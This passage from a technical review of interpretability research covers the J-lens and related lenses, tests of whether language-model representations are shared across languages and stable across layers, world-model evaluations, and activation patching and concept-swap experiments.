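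The lenses differ most in the first half of the network. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the three produces meaningful lists, and the J-lens vectors are nearly perpendicular to those of the other two. Between 38% and 58% of the way through, the cosine similarity between J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token rises from near 0 to about 0.7. This is where the J-lens most often shows concepts that the logit lens doesn't. On the question about the planet, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until 58% of the way through, when "Mars" first appears. The two lenses become more similar after that, and in the last few layers all three show the next token.

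The researchers concede that the logit lens captures much of the same structure and is very useful in practice. The J-lens refines it and takes fairly little compute. It outperformed both alternatives even when the team averaged over only 10 prompts. Other choices, such as holding attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobian, made little difference.

### One token at a time, in no order

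The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can directly identify only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". Adding the vectors for the parts does not solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

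Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. Their *template lens* covers a fixed list of about 12,700 words. For each word, they collected passages that lead up to it, averaged the activations just before it would appear, and adjusted for how activations vary in general. This method handles long words well, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. Their *oracle lens* produces free-form phrases and requires training two additional models.

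*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses the fragments as clues instead. The method takes high-ranking tokens from a lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them into candidate phrases with the original prompt in view. It then derives a direction for each phrase and measures how well it matches the activation. The researchers tested the method on five open models, using 2,400 questions with a hidden multi-token concept. Starting from the J-lens, it placed the concept in its top ten 36.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate was at least 80% for every model, so the main difficulty is generating the right phrase. Because the model sees the prompt when it proposes candidates, a phrase on the list may come from the prompt, so the evidence about the activation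 comes from the matching step.

The lens can find only directions tied to tokens, so any shared format it finds will appear to consist of words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model's workspace may include more than the J-space, and the lens cannot rule that out.

The output is also an unordered list. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model probably represents all three, but the list does not show that the spider has the legs or that there are eight of them. The list could be the same whether the model represents "the dog bit the man" or "the man bit the dog". The lens therefore misses any such relations that the activations encode.

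### Lists that nobody can read

At some positions the top tokens make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these tokens reflect noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. They have not measured how often this happens.

In roughly the first third of the network, the lens usually produces unreadable lists. Either the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens fails to read what is there. Yan and colleagues give a reason to suspect the lens. A single matrix has to approximate more nonlinear computation when a layer is further from the output, and in Qwen3-8B the resulting error was largest in the early layers.

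*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides more direct evidence. The R-lens is a J-lens whose backward pass is modified to treat some quantities as constants, such as the factor by which each normalisation step rescales the stream. This keeps errors from building up over many layers. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first shows it at layer 14. For "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. In all but two of the models tested, removing the R-lens directions from the first half of the layers also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did. On the smallest models, the R-lens was no better than the J-lens at finding concepts.

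So at least part of the early noise comes from the J-lens itself, but this does not show that early layers hold the same kind of content as later ones. "Japan" at the word "sushi" may just be a stored association, retrieved before the model has determined what the question requires.

### Dictionaries and descriptions

Two other methods avoid the restriction to single tokens but have their own drawbacks. One is a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a dictionary it learns. These directions need not correspond to tokens, so one of them could represent prompt injection as a whole. Training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, and its directions are unlabelled. Someone has to examine the texts that activate each one most strongly and decide what it represents, and that judgement can be wrong.

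In a *natural-language autoencoder*, one model describes an activation in whole sentences, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The two train together. The sentences can express relations that a list of tokens leaves out. But the second model can learn to extract useful information from false statements if the first model uses them consistently, so training doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The oracle lens reduces this risk by training its rebuilding model first and then freezing it, but it rebuilds activations much less accurately.

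Once its matrices are computed, the J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer and no additional trained model. It outputs individual words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", rather than sentences, so it cannot make up an explanation. The reader has to infer a line of reasoning from those words, and can also get it wrong.

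## Whether the contents are coherent

A lens uses the same vector for "France" on every text. If a network had separate codes for France in geography and in cooking, the lens would match one of them, or a blend of the two, and its lists would not show that anything was missing. Readable lists are therefore weak evidence that a network's contents are coherent.

The contents can be coherent in three senses, which call for different tests. First, a network might use the same code for a concept whatever kind of input it comes from. Researchers can check this by comparing activations across languages, or by moving them from a prompt in one language to a prompt in another. Second, the contents might settle on one interpretation of the input and keep stable relations to one another across layers. Researchers can test for a single interpretation by feeding in a blend of two concepts, and for stable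 relations by comparing the geometry of different layers. Third, the contents might match the structure of what they represent. For example, a network that has learned routes through a city should make the same predictions at an intersection regardless of the route taken to reach it.

### One code for many kinds of input

Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain combines information from the different senses in a "semantic hub" connected to specialised regions for vision, hearing and so on. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, looked for something similar in language models. A raw similarity score between two activations is hard to interpret, so they asked whether

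similarity(sentence, its translation) > similarity(sentence, unrelated sentence in the other language)

They ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models and recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence. Llama-2 and Llama-3 learned mostly from English text, Baichuan-2 mostly from Chinese, and BLOOM from a more even mixture. In all four, the activations for translated pairs were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, and the gap was widest in the middle layers.

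The pattern was mostly the same for other kinds of input. The activation for "5+3" was closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different total. Activations for images and recordings were closer to those for their own captions or labels, such as "duck quacking", than to those for mismatched text. A stricter test compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with two formal descriptions of who did what to whom, one correct and one with the names swapped, so both contained the same words. The correct description was still closer to the sentence, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

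Activations can be similar without any later layer using the similarity, so Wu and colleagues used English words to edit the activations for one kind of input.

| Input | Edit | Result at the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, such as "4=1+" | Shift from "three" towards "two" | "2+1" instead of "3" in over 90% of 846 sums |
| Python code ending in "range(" | Shift from "end" towards "start" | Two arguments instead of one in 67% of 159 cases |
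| Image with two colours | Replace one colour with the vector for another colour's name | Model names the new colour and the untouched one in over 80% of 48 cases |

They also steered the tone of Spanish and Chinese text with the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad". This worked about as well as steering with the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words.

The colour experiment is the most convincing of these. An edit that simply made the model more likely to say "green" would have affected its answer about both colours, but the model still named the untouched one correctly. The arithmetic result is weaker than it looks, because once the model has written "4=1+2", the missing "+1" is apparent from the text. The repair therefore doesn't show that the edit reached the model's internal arithmetic. All the figures also come from the strength or layer that worked best.

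### Separating a concept from its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether the concept in a network could be changed without changing the language, and vice versa. They used *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of the network (the source) into the same layer of another run (the target). Each prompt gave Llama 2 7B five example translations and then a new word to translate. In a typical pair, the source task was to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the target task was to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese.

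The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. In layers 0 to 11 this had little effect, and the model answered with the Chinese word for lemon. In layers 12 to 16 it answered "limone", the Italian for lemon, so the language had changed but the concept had not. From about layer 17 it answered "libro", the Italian for book. At this position, then, the model settles the output language several layers before it brings in the concept. (The order isn't universal. Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite one.)

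This result fits two accounts. The network might represent the concept and the language separately. Or it might have a distinct code for "book in German", along with machinery for translating each pair of languages. To tell them apart, the researchers took activations from the word to be translated in five prompts, each with a different input language, and averaged them. If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

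average = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept survives. If each language has its own tangled code, the average is a mixture that may not stand for anything.

The model was more likely to give the right Chinese word when the researchers patched in the average than when they patched in an activation from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so the gain doesn't come just from smoothing out noise. They found the same benefit in five other models, including one with 70 billion parameters and one trained to be multilingual.

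The main experiment has a flaw. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average already contained a contribution from the Chinese word. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers patched averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a definition, and scored the results by their similarity to reference definitions. When the definition was in English, none of the averaged prompts were. The definitions were still about as good as, or better than, those the model gave when asked directly, and averaging over several languages worked slightly better than using one.

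Even so, averaging can't rule out separate codes. If the network had a different code for "book" in each language, and a separate mechanism for reading each one, five weak signals could add up to a strong signal for the right answer. A shared code is the simpler explanation, particularly because the same averages worked for both translation and definition, but it has been tested mainly on easy words. Dumas and colleagues did not study words specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, and they say that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways.

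### Is the shared code English?

When Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3 as it read 1,000 passages of Chinese, the early layers showed nothing useful. After layer 17, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself, and this lasted until layer 31, almost the end of the network. In Baichuan-2, English text instead produced mostly Chinese tokens in the middle layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

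These models may only appear to translate everything into their main language, compute, and translate back. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests how in a commentary published alongside that of Dehaene and colleagues. English tokens are more common in the training data, so their output vectors may be longer. Longer vectors produce scores that vary more, and tokens whose scores vary more are more likely to appear in a list of the highest scores. The English word could therefore top the list even if the activation stood for the concept in no particular language. Nanda also expects the vectors for "big" and its Chinese equivalent to overlap substantially, in which case swapping one partly swaps the other.

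The evidence from Baichuan-2 is inconclusive because Chinese tokens are common in its training data. BLOOM is more informative. Its activations for translations of the same sentence are similar, but its middle layers show no dominant language, and the tokens nearest to the activations in those layers are mostly symbols with no clear meaning. So a network can have a shared code that doesn't resemble English.

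Nanda's worry therefore weakens the claim that models "think in English" much more than the claim that they share a code across languages. Comparisons of translated sentences and patching between languages don't pass through the vocabulary, so the length of a token's vector can't affect them. If the English and Chinese vectors for "big" overlap except for a component that marks the language, that overlap is a shared code of the kind Dumas and colleagues describe. Nanda still thinks that, on balance, the Claude results suggest English is the default, though he suspects Chinese models use a mixture.

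### Settling on one interpretation

A network with one code for each country could still be incoherent if it held a vague blend of France and Japan where the text mentions only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a token that doesn't exist. A transformer begins by replacing each token with a vector, its *embedding*. In a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

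(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

At α = 0 the input is purely B, and at α = 1 it is purely A. The team used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, varied α from 0 to 1, and recorded the activation at the mixed token in every layer. They then measured how far it had moved from its pure-B value towards its pure-A value. Writing h for the activation, this is

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is 0 for a pure B and 1 for a pure A, whatever the layer. It makes no use of the J-lens.

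In the early layers, the share rose smoothly and roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. The team measured how much α had to increase for the share to go from 10% to 90%, which would be 0.8 for an exactly proportional response. This width fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth, so the shift from a proportional response to a threshold was spread over those layers. The part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors had a slightly sharper transition than the rest and reached its sharpest point earlier.

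The researchers also chose, for each pair, the value of α at which the input was most ambiguous on average. In the early layers, nearly every trial had a share close to 0.5. Around halfway through the network, the J-space component had split into two groups, one near 0 and one near 1, while many trials still showed a blend in the rest of the activation. By the middle of the workspace layers, the rest of the activation had split too. This result partly depends on the first. If every sentence produces a sharp jump, but at a slightly different α, then most sentences will already be on one side or the other at the average threshold.

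The experiment has a parallel in neuroscience. When a stimulus becomes strong enough for a person to notice it, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads about a quarter of a second later, which Dehaene and Naccache call *ignition*. A stimulus at the threshold can produce either the full response or very little. In their commentary, Dehaene and colleagues wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in Claude, and added after seeing the mixed-embedding results that the J-space quickly moves to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They had proposed a somewhat different test, which was to present one stimulus at increasing strength, such as an image with rising contrast, and see whether its representation switches on suddenly. The mixed embeddings varied the balance between two alternatives that were both present, so they show how the network chooses between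 contents but give less evidence about how a single faint content enters the J-space.

Another possible, less interesting explanation for the sharp switch is that the network simply pushes an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar one, since a blend of two country names never occurs in ordinary text. That would still be a kind of coherence, because later layers would receive one country rather than a mixture, but it need not involve a workspace. Real ambiguity, such as a sentence with two plausible readings, would be a better test of whether the network settles on one interpretation. The network could also settle on one country while representing other concepts, since the J-space can hold several at once.

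### A band of layers with a common geometry

The switch happens at about the depth where several measurements of the J-lens also change. Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into an early region, a long middle region they call the workspace layers (from about 38% to 92% of the depth), and a short final region that prepares the next token.

Their main evidence is a comparison of J-lens vectors between layers. The vectors for "France" at two layers may point in different directions even if the layers organise countries in the same way, so the comparison needs to look at relations between tokens. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, does this. For each layer, subtract the average vector from all the vectors, then take the inner product of every pair to make a table. If K is the table for one layer and L the table for another, then

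CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of tokens i and j. The score is 1 when the tables are identical or differ only in scale. If France is close to Spain and far from "banana" at both layers, this pulls the score up.

The scores for Sonnet 4.5 group its layers into three blocks, and layers resemble others in their own block more than those outside it. The researchers add that the boundaries are more gradual in some models, and that looking at only 25 evenly spaced layers makes them seem sharper than they are. Nanda found similar but less distinct blocks in an open Qwen model. Neighbouring layers would resemble each other in almost any transformer, because each one only adds an update to the stream, so the informative finding is that the similarity extends across the long middle region and drops at its edges.

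CKA has known weaknesses, and some of them matter here:

- Rotating all the vectors of one layer leaves the score unchanged. The scrambled version of Othello described earlier would therefore get a high score, although its board directions were unrelated to those of the standard game.
- A few long vectors can dominate. If one token's vector is ten times longer than the others at both layers, its own entry in each table is about 100 times larger, and the product of the two entries is about 10,000 times larger. The score may then say little about ordinary tokens.
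- Unrelated vectors can score well above zero. For n random vectors in d dimensions, the expected score is roughly d / (d + n). With 1,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 0.5.

To correct for chance, researchers can shuffle which vector belongs to which token at one of the layers, recompute the score many times, and measure how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. Some versions of CKA also remove the bias directly. The correction should be small if the comparison covers a whole vocabulary, since the formula gives a chance score of about 0.05 for 100,000 tokens in 5,000 dimensions. Correcting for chance would not solve the problem with the long vectors, though, because a few tokens can dominate a score that is far above chance.

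Other measurements give about the same boundaries. Before the middle region, the J-lens almost never predicts the model's next token, and its scores look like random noise. At the start of the region, some tokens begin to stand out, and the top token tends to persist from one position in the text to the next. In the last few layers, the top token persists less and the J-lens predicts the next token much more accurately. The J-lens vectors occupy only a small part of the stream's dimensions in the early layers, then spread to most of them.

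All of these measurements come from the J-lens, and the R-lens results suggest that some of the noise in the early layers comes from the J-lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer the mixed-embedding experiment as evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. They also found, using only the network's weights, that the directions in which MLP neurons write connect unusually strongly with the attention heads near the start of the region. Something probably changes at this depth, but the evidence doesn't establish that the layers before it are empty.

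### Street maps and game boards

A network could have a stable code for each street in a city and still connect the streets incorrectly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested for this kind of error in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a city, where the states are intersections and each turn leads from one to another, or a board game, where the states are positions and each move leads to a new one.

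A common test of such a network is whether its next predicted token is legal, but this test can be very misleading. The researchers give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

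They proposed two stricter tests. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks that the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states and looks for continuations that are legal after one but not the other. These continuations may be many moves long, so testing only the next move can miss them. The program that plays at random fails the distinction test completely because it treats every state the same.

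The team then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions derived from taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activations also appeared to encode the current location. But they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predicted routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The transformers' route planning also failed when the researchers added detours to a journey. Networks trained on Othello and logic puzzles also did well on ordinary tests but fell far short of a correct model of the game or puzzle.

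One objection is that the results can depend on the probability cutoff used to decide which continuations the network "allows". The tests need a cutoff because a language model gives every token some probability. Vafa and colleagues tried several. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes these cutoffs as sensitive and replaces them with a search for adversarial sequences, which are legal sequences chosen to expose the network's errors. It also says the literature remains divided. Some studies of chess and Othello argue that the networks' internal models match the real game, while a 2024 study found the Othello network's model to be fragmented.

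A more basic limit is that the tests measure only outputs, so a wrong turn might come from a faulty map or from a later component that misuses a good one. The results are therefore compatible with the earlier Othello experiments, in which editing the network's internal representation of a disc changed its predicted moves as the rules require. A network can use a board representation for most of its next moves and also rely on shortcuts that contradict it in rare positions. The street maps do show that a probe's ability to read the current location doesn't establish that the network has a coherent map.

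### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, approached the question through what a network learns next. If it has learned the state of a system, a little training on a new task should lead it to generalise in terms of that state. In Othello, for example, researchers can assign every board a random label of 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled games, and examine its guesses for other games. They repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores:

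respects state = how often its guesses agree for two games that reach the same board

distinguishes state = 1 − how often its guesses agree for two games that reach different boards

Both are necessary, because a network that always predicts 0 scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. Unlike a linear probe, this method gives the same result whether the network represents discs as black and white or as mine and yours. It also helps when a probe can decode several descriptions of the state but its results don't show which one the network uses.

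In the best-known experiment, the team trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, including in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical law, which changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

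The Othello networks also failed, tending to treat different boards as alike when they had the same legal next moves. Models with better scores on these tests were more successful at learning new tasks that depended on the state, so the scores measure something of practical value.

The planetary result is limited evidence about coherence. Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry before Newton explained them with forces. A network that did the same would lack Newton's model but might still have a consistent model of ellipses. The force on a planet also depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit, so representing the mass would barely have helped the network with its original task. Vafa and colleagues could fairly reply that a consistent model of any kind should not yield a different law for each sample. But the laws come from a network after further training,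 and that training may have built a new shortcut without using what the network already represented.

### The same output from fractured parts

A network that gives all the right answers might still have badly organised internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. "Fractured" means the network splits what should be one concept into disconnected, partly redundant pieces. "Entangled" means pieces that should be independent interfere with each other.

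The evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Some emerged from an open-ended evolutionary search, and others learned to reproduce the same images through gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks were far more orderly inside than the trained ones, which were disorganized. Because the networks are so small, the researchers could show what every neuron contributes as a separate picture.

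This is a good demonstration that identical outputs do not imply similar representations, but it is weak evidence about language models. Reusable parts don't help a network that only has to draw one picture, but they would be very useful in a language model, which processes "France" in millions of sentences. The averaging experiments suggest that representations of common nouns, at least, are not split by language. Truth may be different, since the probes described earlier found both general directions and directions that worked only in particular domains.

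*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which is sympathetic to the fracture hypothesis, explains why ordinary evaluation would miss the problem. Two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still respond differently to an intervention. If a network has two codes for France that always appear together, any probe or lens that finds one will seem to work everywhere. The split shows up only when someone changes just one of the codes, because some answers then switch to the new country while others stay with France.

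## Changing the content and predicting the behaviour

A representation can pass every test that only looks at activations even if the rest of the network never uses it. A concept that the network has split into two codes can also pass these tests. To test causal efficacy, researchers change a content while the network is running and check whether the output changes as they would predict from the new content.

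### Patching, steering and interchange

The simplest such change is activation patching, the method used in the translation experiments with "book" and "lemon". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks. They run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace that component's activation with the stored one, and check whether the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

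A whole activation carries many contents at once, so replacing all of it doesn't isolate any one of them. *Subspace patching* replaces only the part along a chosen direction v of length 1. If h_A is the stored activation and h_B is the one in the current run,

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

The edited activation has run A's reading along v and keeps everything else from run B.

In *steering*, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to h, giving h′ = h + αv, and chooses the strength α by hand. This needs no second run. A negative α weakens the concept. Removing the whole component along v is called ablation.

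An *interchange intervention* is a patch that tests an explicit hypothesis. The researcher writes a small program that might describe the network, such as "identify the landmark, look up its city, print the city". Changing the landmark inside the program gives a predicted output, and patching the corresponding part of the network tests the prediction. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the program's.

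Researchers often don't know which directions correspond to a variable in the program. *Distributed alignment search* finds them by learning a change of coordinates T while the network's weights stay fixed. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the edit as

h′ = T⁻¹((I − D) T h_target + D T h_source)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the variable's coordinates. The edit takes those coordinates from the source and the others from the target, then translates the result back. Training adjusts T until the edited network gives the predicted outputs as often as possible. This can find directions that nobody would have guessed, but it also means that a successful prediction is partly a product of the search.

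### Exchanging two concepts

The swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* needs neither a second run nor any training on the task. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of a source concept, v_s, and a target concept, v_t. The edit is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. The function σ swaps the two amounts.

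Take v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 0.8, 5). The second coordinate of h requires 0.8 c_t = 0.8, so c_t = 1. The first requires c_s + 0.6 c_t = 3, so c_s = 2.4. The swap turns (2.4, 1) into (1, 2.4), and

h′ = 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (2.44, 1.92, 5)

The 5 stays as it was, because it lies outside the plane of the two vectors. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the vectors overlap. The inner product of h with v_t is 2.44, which suggests that the activation contains a lot of the target concept, but 1.44 of that comes from the source concept. After the swap, the inner products have changed places: 2.44 with v_s and 3 with v_t. The activation also keeps its length. (Both of these hold exactly only when the two vectors are equally long, as they are here.)

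If an activation contains neither concept, both amounts are close to zero and the swap does almost nothing. Researchers can therefore apply the swap at every position in a text and across a band of layers, without deciding in advance where the concept is. Dehaene and colleagues remark that neuroscientists would like to run such an experiment but still cannot.

### Legs, rhymes and sums

One of the test prompts reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the top answer changed to "6".

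They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, picking each replacement concept at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A trial succeeded only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are strong results, because damage to the activation would hardly ever produce the answer that fits a randomly chosen replacement.

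The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may not use the intermediate concept on those prompts, or may represent it along a direction that differs from the J-lens vector. The second explanation clearly applies to names that span several tokens. One prompt identifies a composer only by two ballets, *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and asks for his nationality. The model answered "Russian", and swapping the J-lens vectors of the fragments "tch" and "beeth" didn't change the answer. Swapping the template lens's vectors of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed it to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a prompt about Beethoven. Across 112 pairs, the J-lens swap succeeded much less often with longer names, while the template-lens swap succeeded about equally often at every length.

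Another test involved planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continues with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Before the model writes any of the second line, the lens shows "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changes the ending to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is most informative because the swap didn't involve either word. The model seems to have used the planned rhyme to choose a word that leads up to it.

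In a third case, the prompt describes a series of choices between A and B that ends in A, and tells the model that the last outcome made it happy or sad. The model has to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. The prompt mentions both strategies, but the lens strongly shows only words for the appropriate one, such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these contents between the happy and sad versions reversed the model's choice in both.

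The most detailed case is a sum that Opus 4.5 completes correctly with 49:

( 4 + 17 ) × 2 + 7 =

Its intermediate results are 21 and 42, and its answer is 49. In the J-lens, 21 reaches the top rank about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. To check this order without the lens, the researchers averaged the activations from many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, then subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21. They added the difference to the activation at one layer at a time. This redirected the answer at around 71% of the depth and had no effect much earlier or later. The same procedure worked for 42 at around 79%, and for 49 only in the last few layers. The layer may matter because an early edit comes before the model has computed the number, and a late one comes after the model has used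 it.

Swaps on the same sum in Sonnet 4.5 show that the model uses these intermediates in its later calculations. In each of the following cases, the predicted answer had a negligible probability before the swap and became the most probable answer after it.

| Swap | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

The third swap was included because the lens results suggested that the model merges "× 2" into a single operation, doubling. Swapping the 4 or the 17, however, had essentially no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space. Swapping the final 7 substantially raised the predicted answer's probability, but 49 remained the most likely answer.

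### Does the swap bring the answer with it?

There is a way to explain the two-step results without any intermediate step. Nanda describes it in the commentary published with that of Dehaene and colleagues. Suppose the directions for countries and capitals share parts:

France = "Frenchness" + "country"

Paris = "Frenchness" + "capital"

A model asked to name the capital of the country that makes champagne might work out separately that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, then add the two without ever looking up a capital. Swapping France for China would replace "Frenchness" with "Chineseness", and the sum would be Beijing. In a simpler version of the objection, the vector for "spider" happens to overlap with the one for "8", so swapping the animal also swaps part of the answer.

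Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate or the answer in different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate worked only through an answer hidden inside it, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda regards this as evidence against both versions of the objection, though he found the two swaps about equally effective on some prompts in an open Qwen model. Because the 17% figure is a median, the answer may still be swapped along with the intermediate on some prompts.

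The other cases are harder to explain by overlap. If 63 simply overlapped with some answer, swapping it in should favour that answer every time, but it leads to 70 when it replaces 42 and to 133 when it replaces 21. In the choice between A and B, only the history in that prompt connects the word "switch" to the letter B.

### Which part of the representation matters

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect the model's reasoning, but other directions for the same concepts might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used the probes for unspoken intermediates described earlier, which they had built by averaging activations without using the lens. They split each probe into a J-space component made of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of the probe's variance, and a non-J-space component containing the rest. They then ran the swap with each component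 on 90 two-step prompts.

| What the swap exchanges | Answers that follow the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space components of the probes | 61% |
| Non-J-space components | 28% |
| Non-J-space components, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

When researchers change the larger, non-J-space component in one layer, later layers may derive the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. The clamp in the last row blocks this route by holding the original concept's J-space coordinates at the values recorded in an undisturbed run. With the clamp, the swap's success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the non-J-space component's influence seems to pass through the J-space.

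The way J-lens vectors are constructed explains part of this contrast. They come from derivatives of the model's output, which favours directions that affect that output. An average over prompts about China also includes whatever else those prompts have in common, and later layers may not use much of that. But the derivatives select for making the model more likely to output "China", which doesn't guarantee the correct answers to questions about China that the test counts.

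The clamp is also an imperfect control because it keeps the new concept out of the J-space by holding the old one in place. Some of the drop could come from the old concept outweighing the new one, rather than from the loss of a route. A clamp that set the coordinates to a neutral value would help separate these explanations.

### How a patch can switch on a dormant pathway

When a patch along some direction changes the output as predicted, it is tempting to conclude that the network was already using that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that this doesn't follow. Consider two perpendicular directions of length 1 in a network's activations:

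- d is *disconnected*. Activations for two prompts A and B differ along it, but no later part of the network responds to it.
- m is *dormant*. Later parts would respond to a change along it, but the activations for A and B are the same along it.

Patching along d does nothing because nothing reads it, and patching along m does nothing because there is no difference to copy. Now patch along the combined direction v = (d + m)/√2. Write Δ for the difference between the two prompts along d. Since they don't differ along m,

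v · h_A − v · h_B = Δ/√2

and the patched activation is

h_B′ = h_B + (Δ/√2) v = h_B + (Δ/2) d + (Δ/2) m

The d term does not affect later layers, but the m term does. The patch therefore uses a difference that normally has no effect to activate a direction that is normally inactive, and the output changes as if v had carried the information all along.

A network with three hidden units illustrates this. An input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit determines the output, since the first is disconnected from it and the second is dormant, with a value of 0 for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the sum of the first two directions changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had overwritten the third unit.

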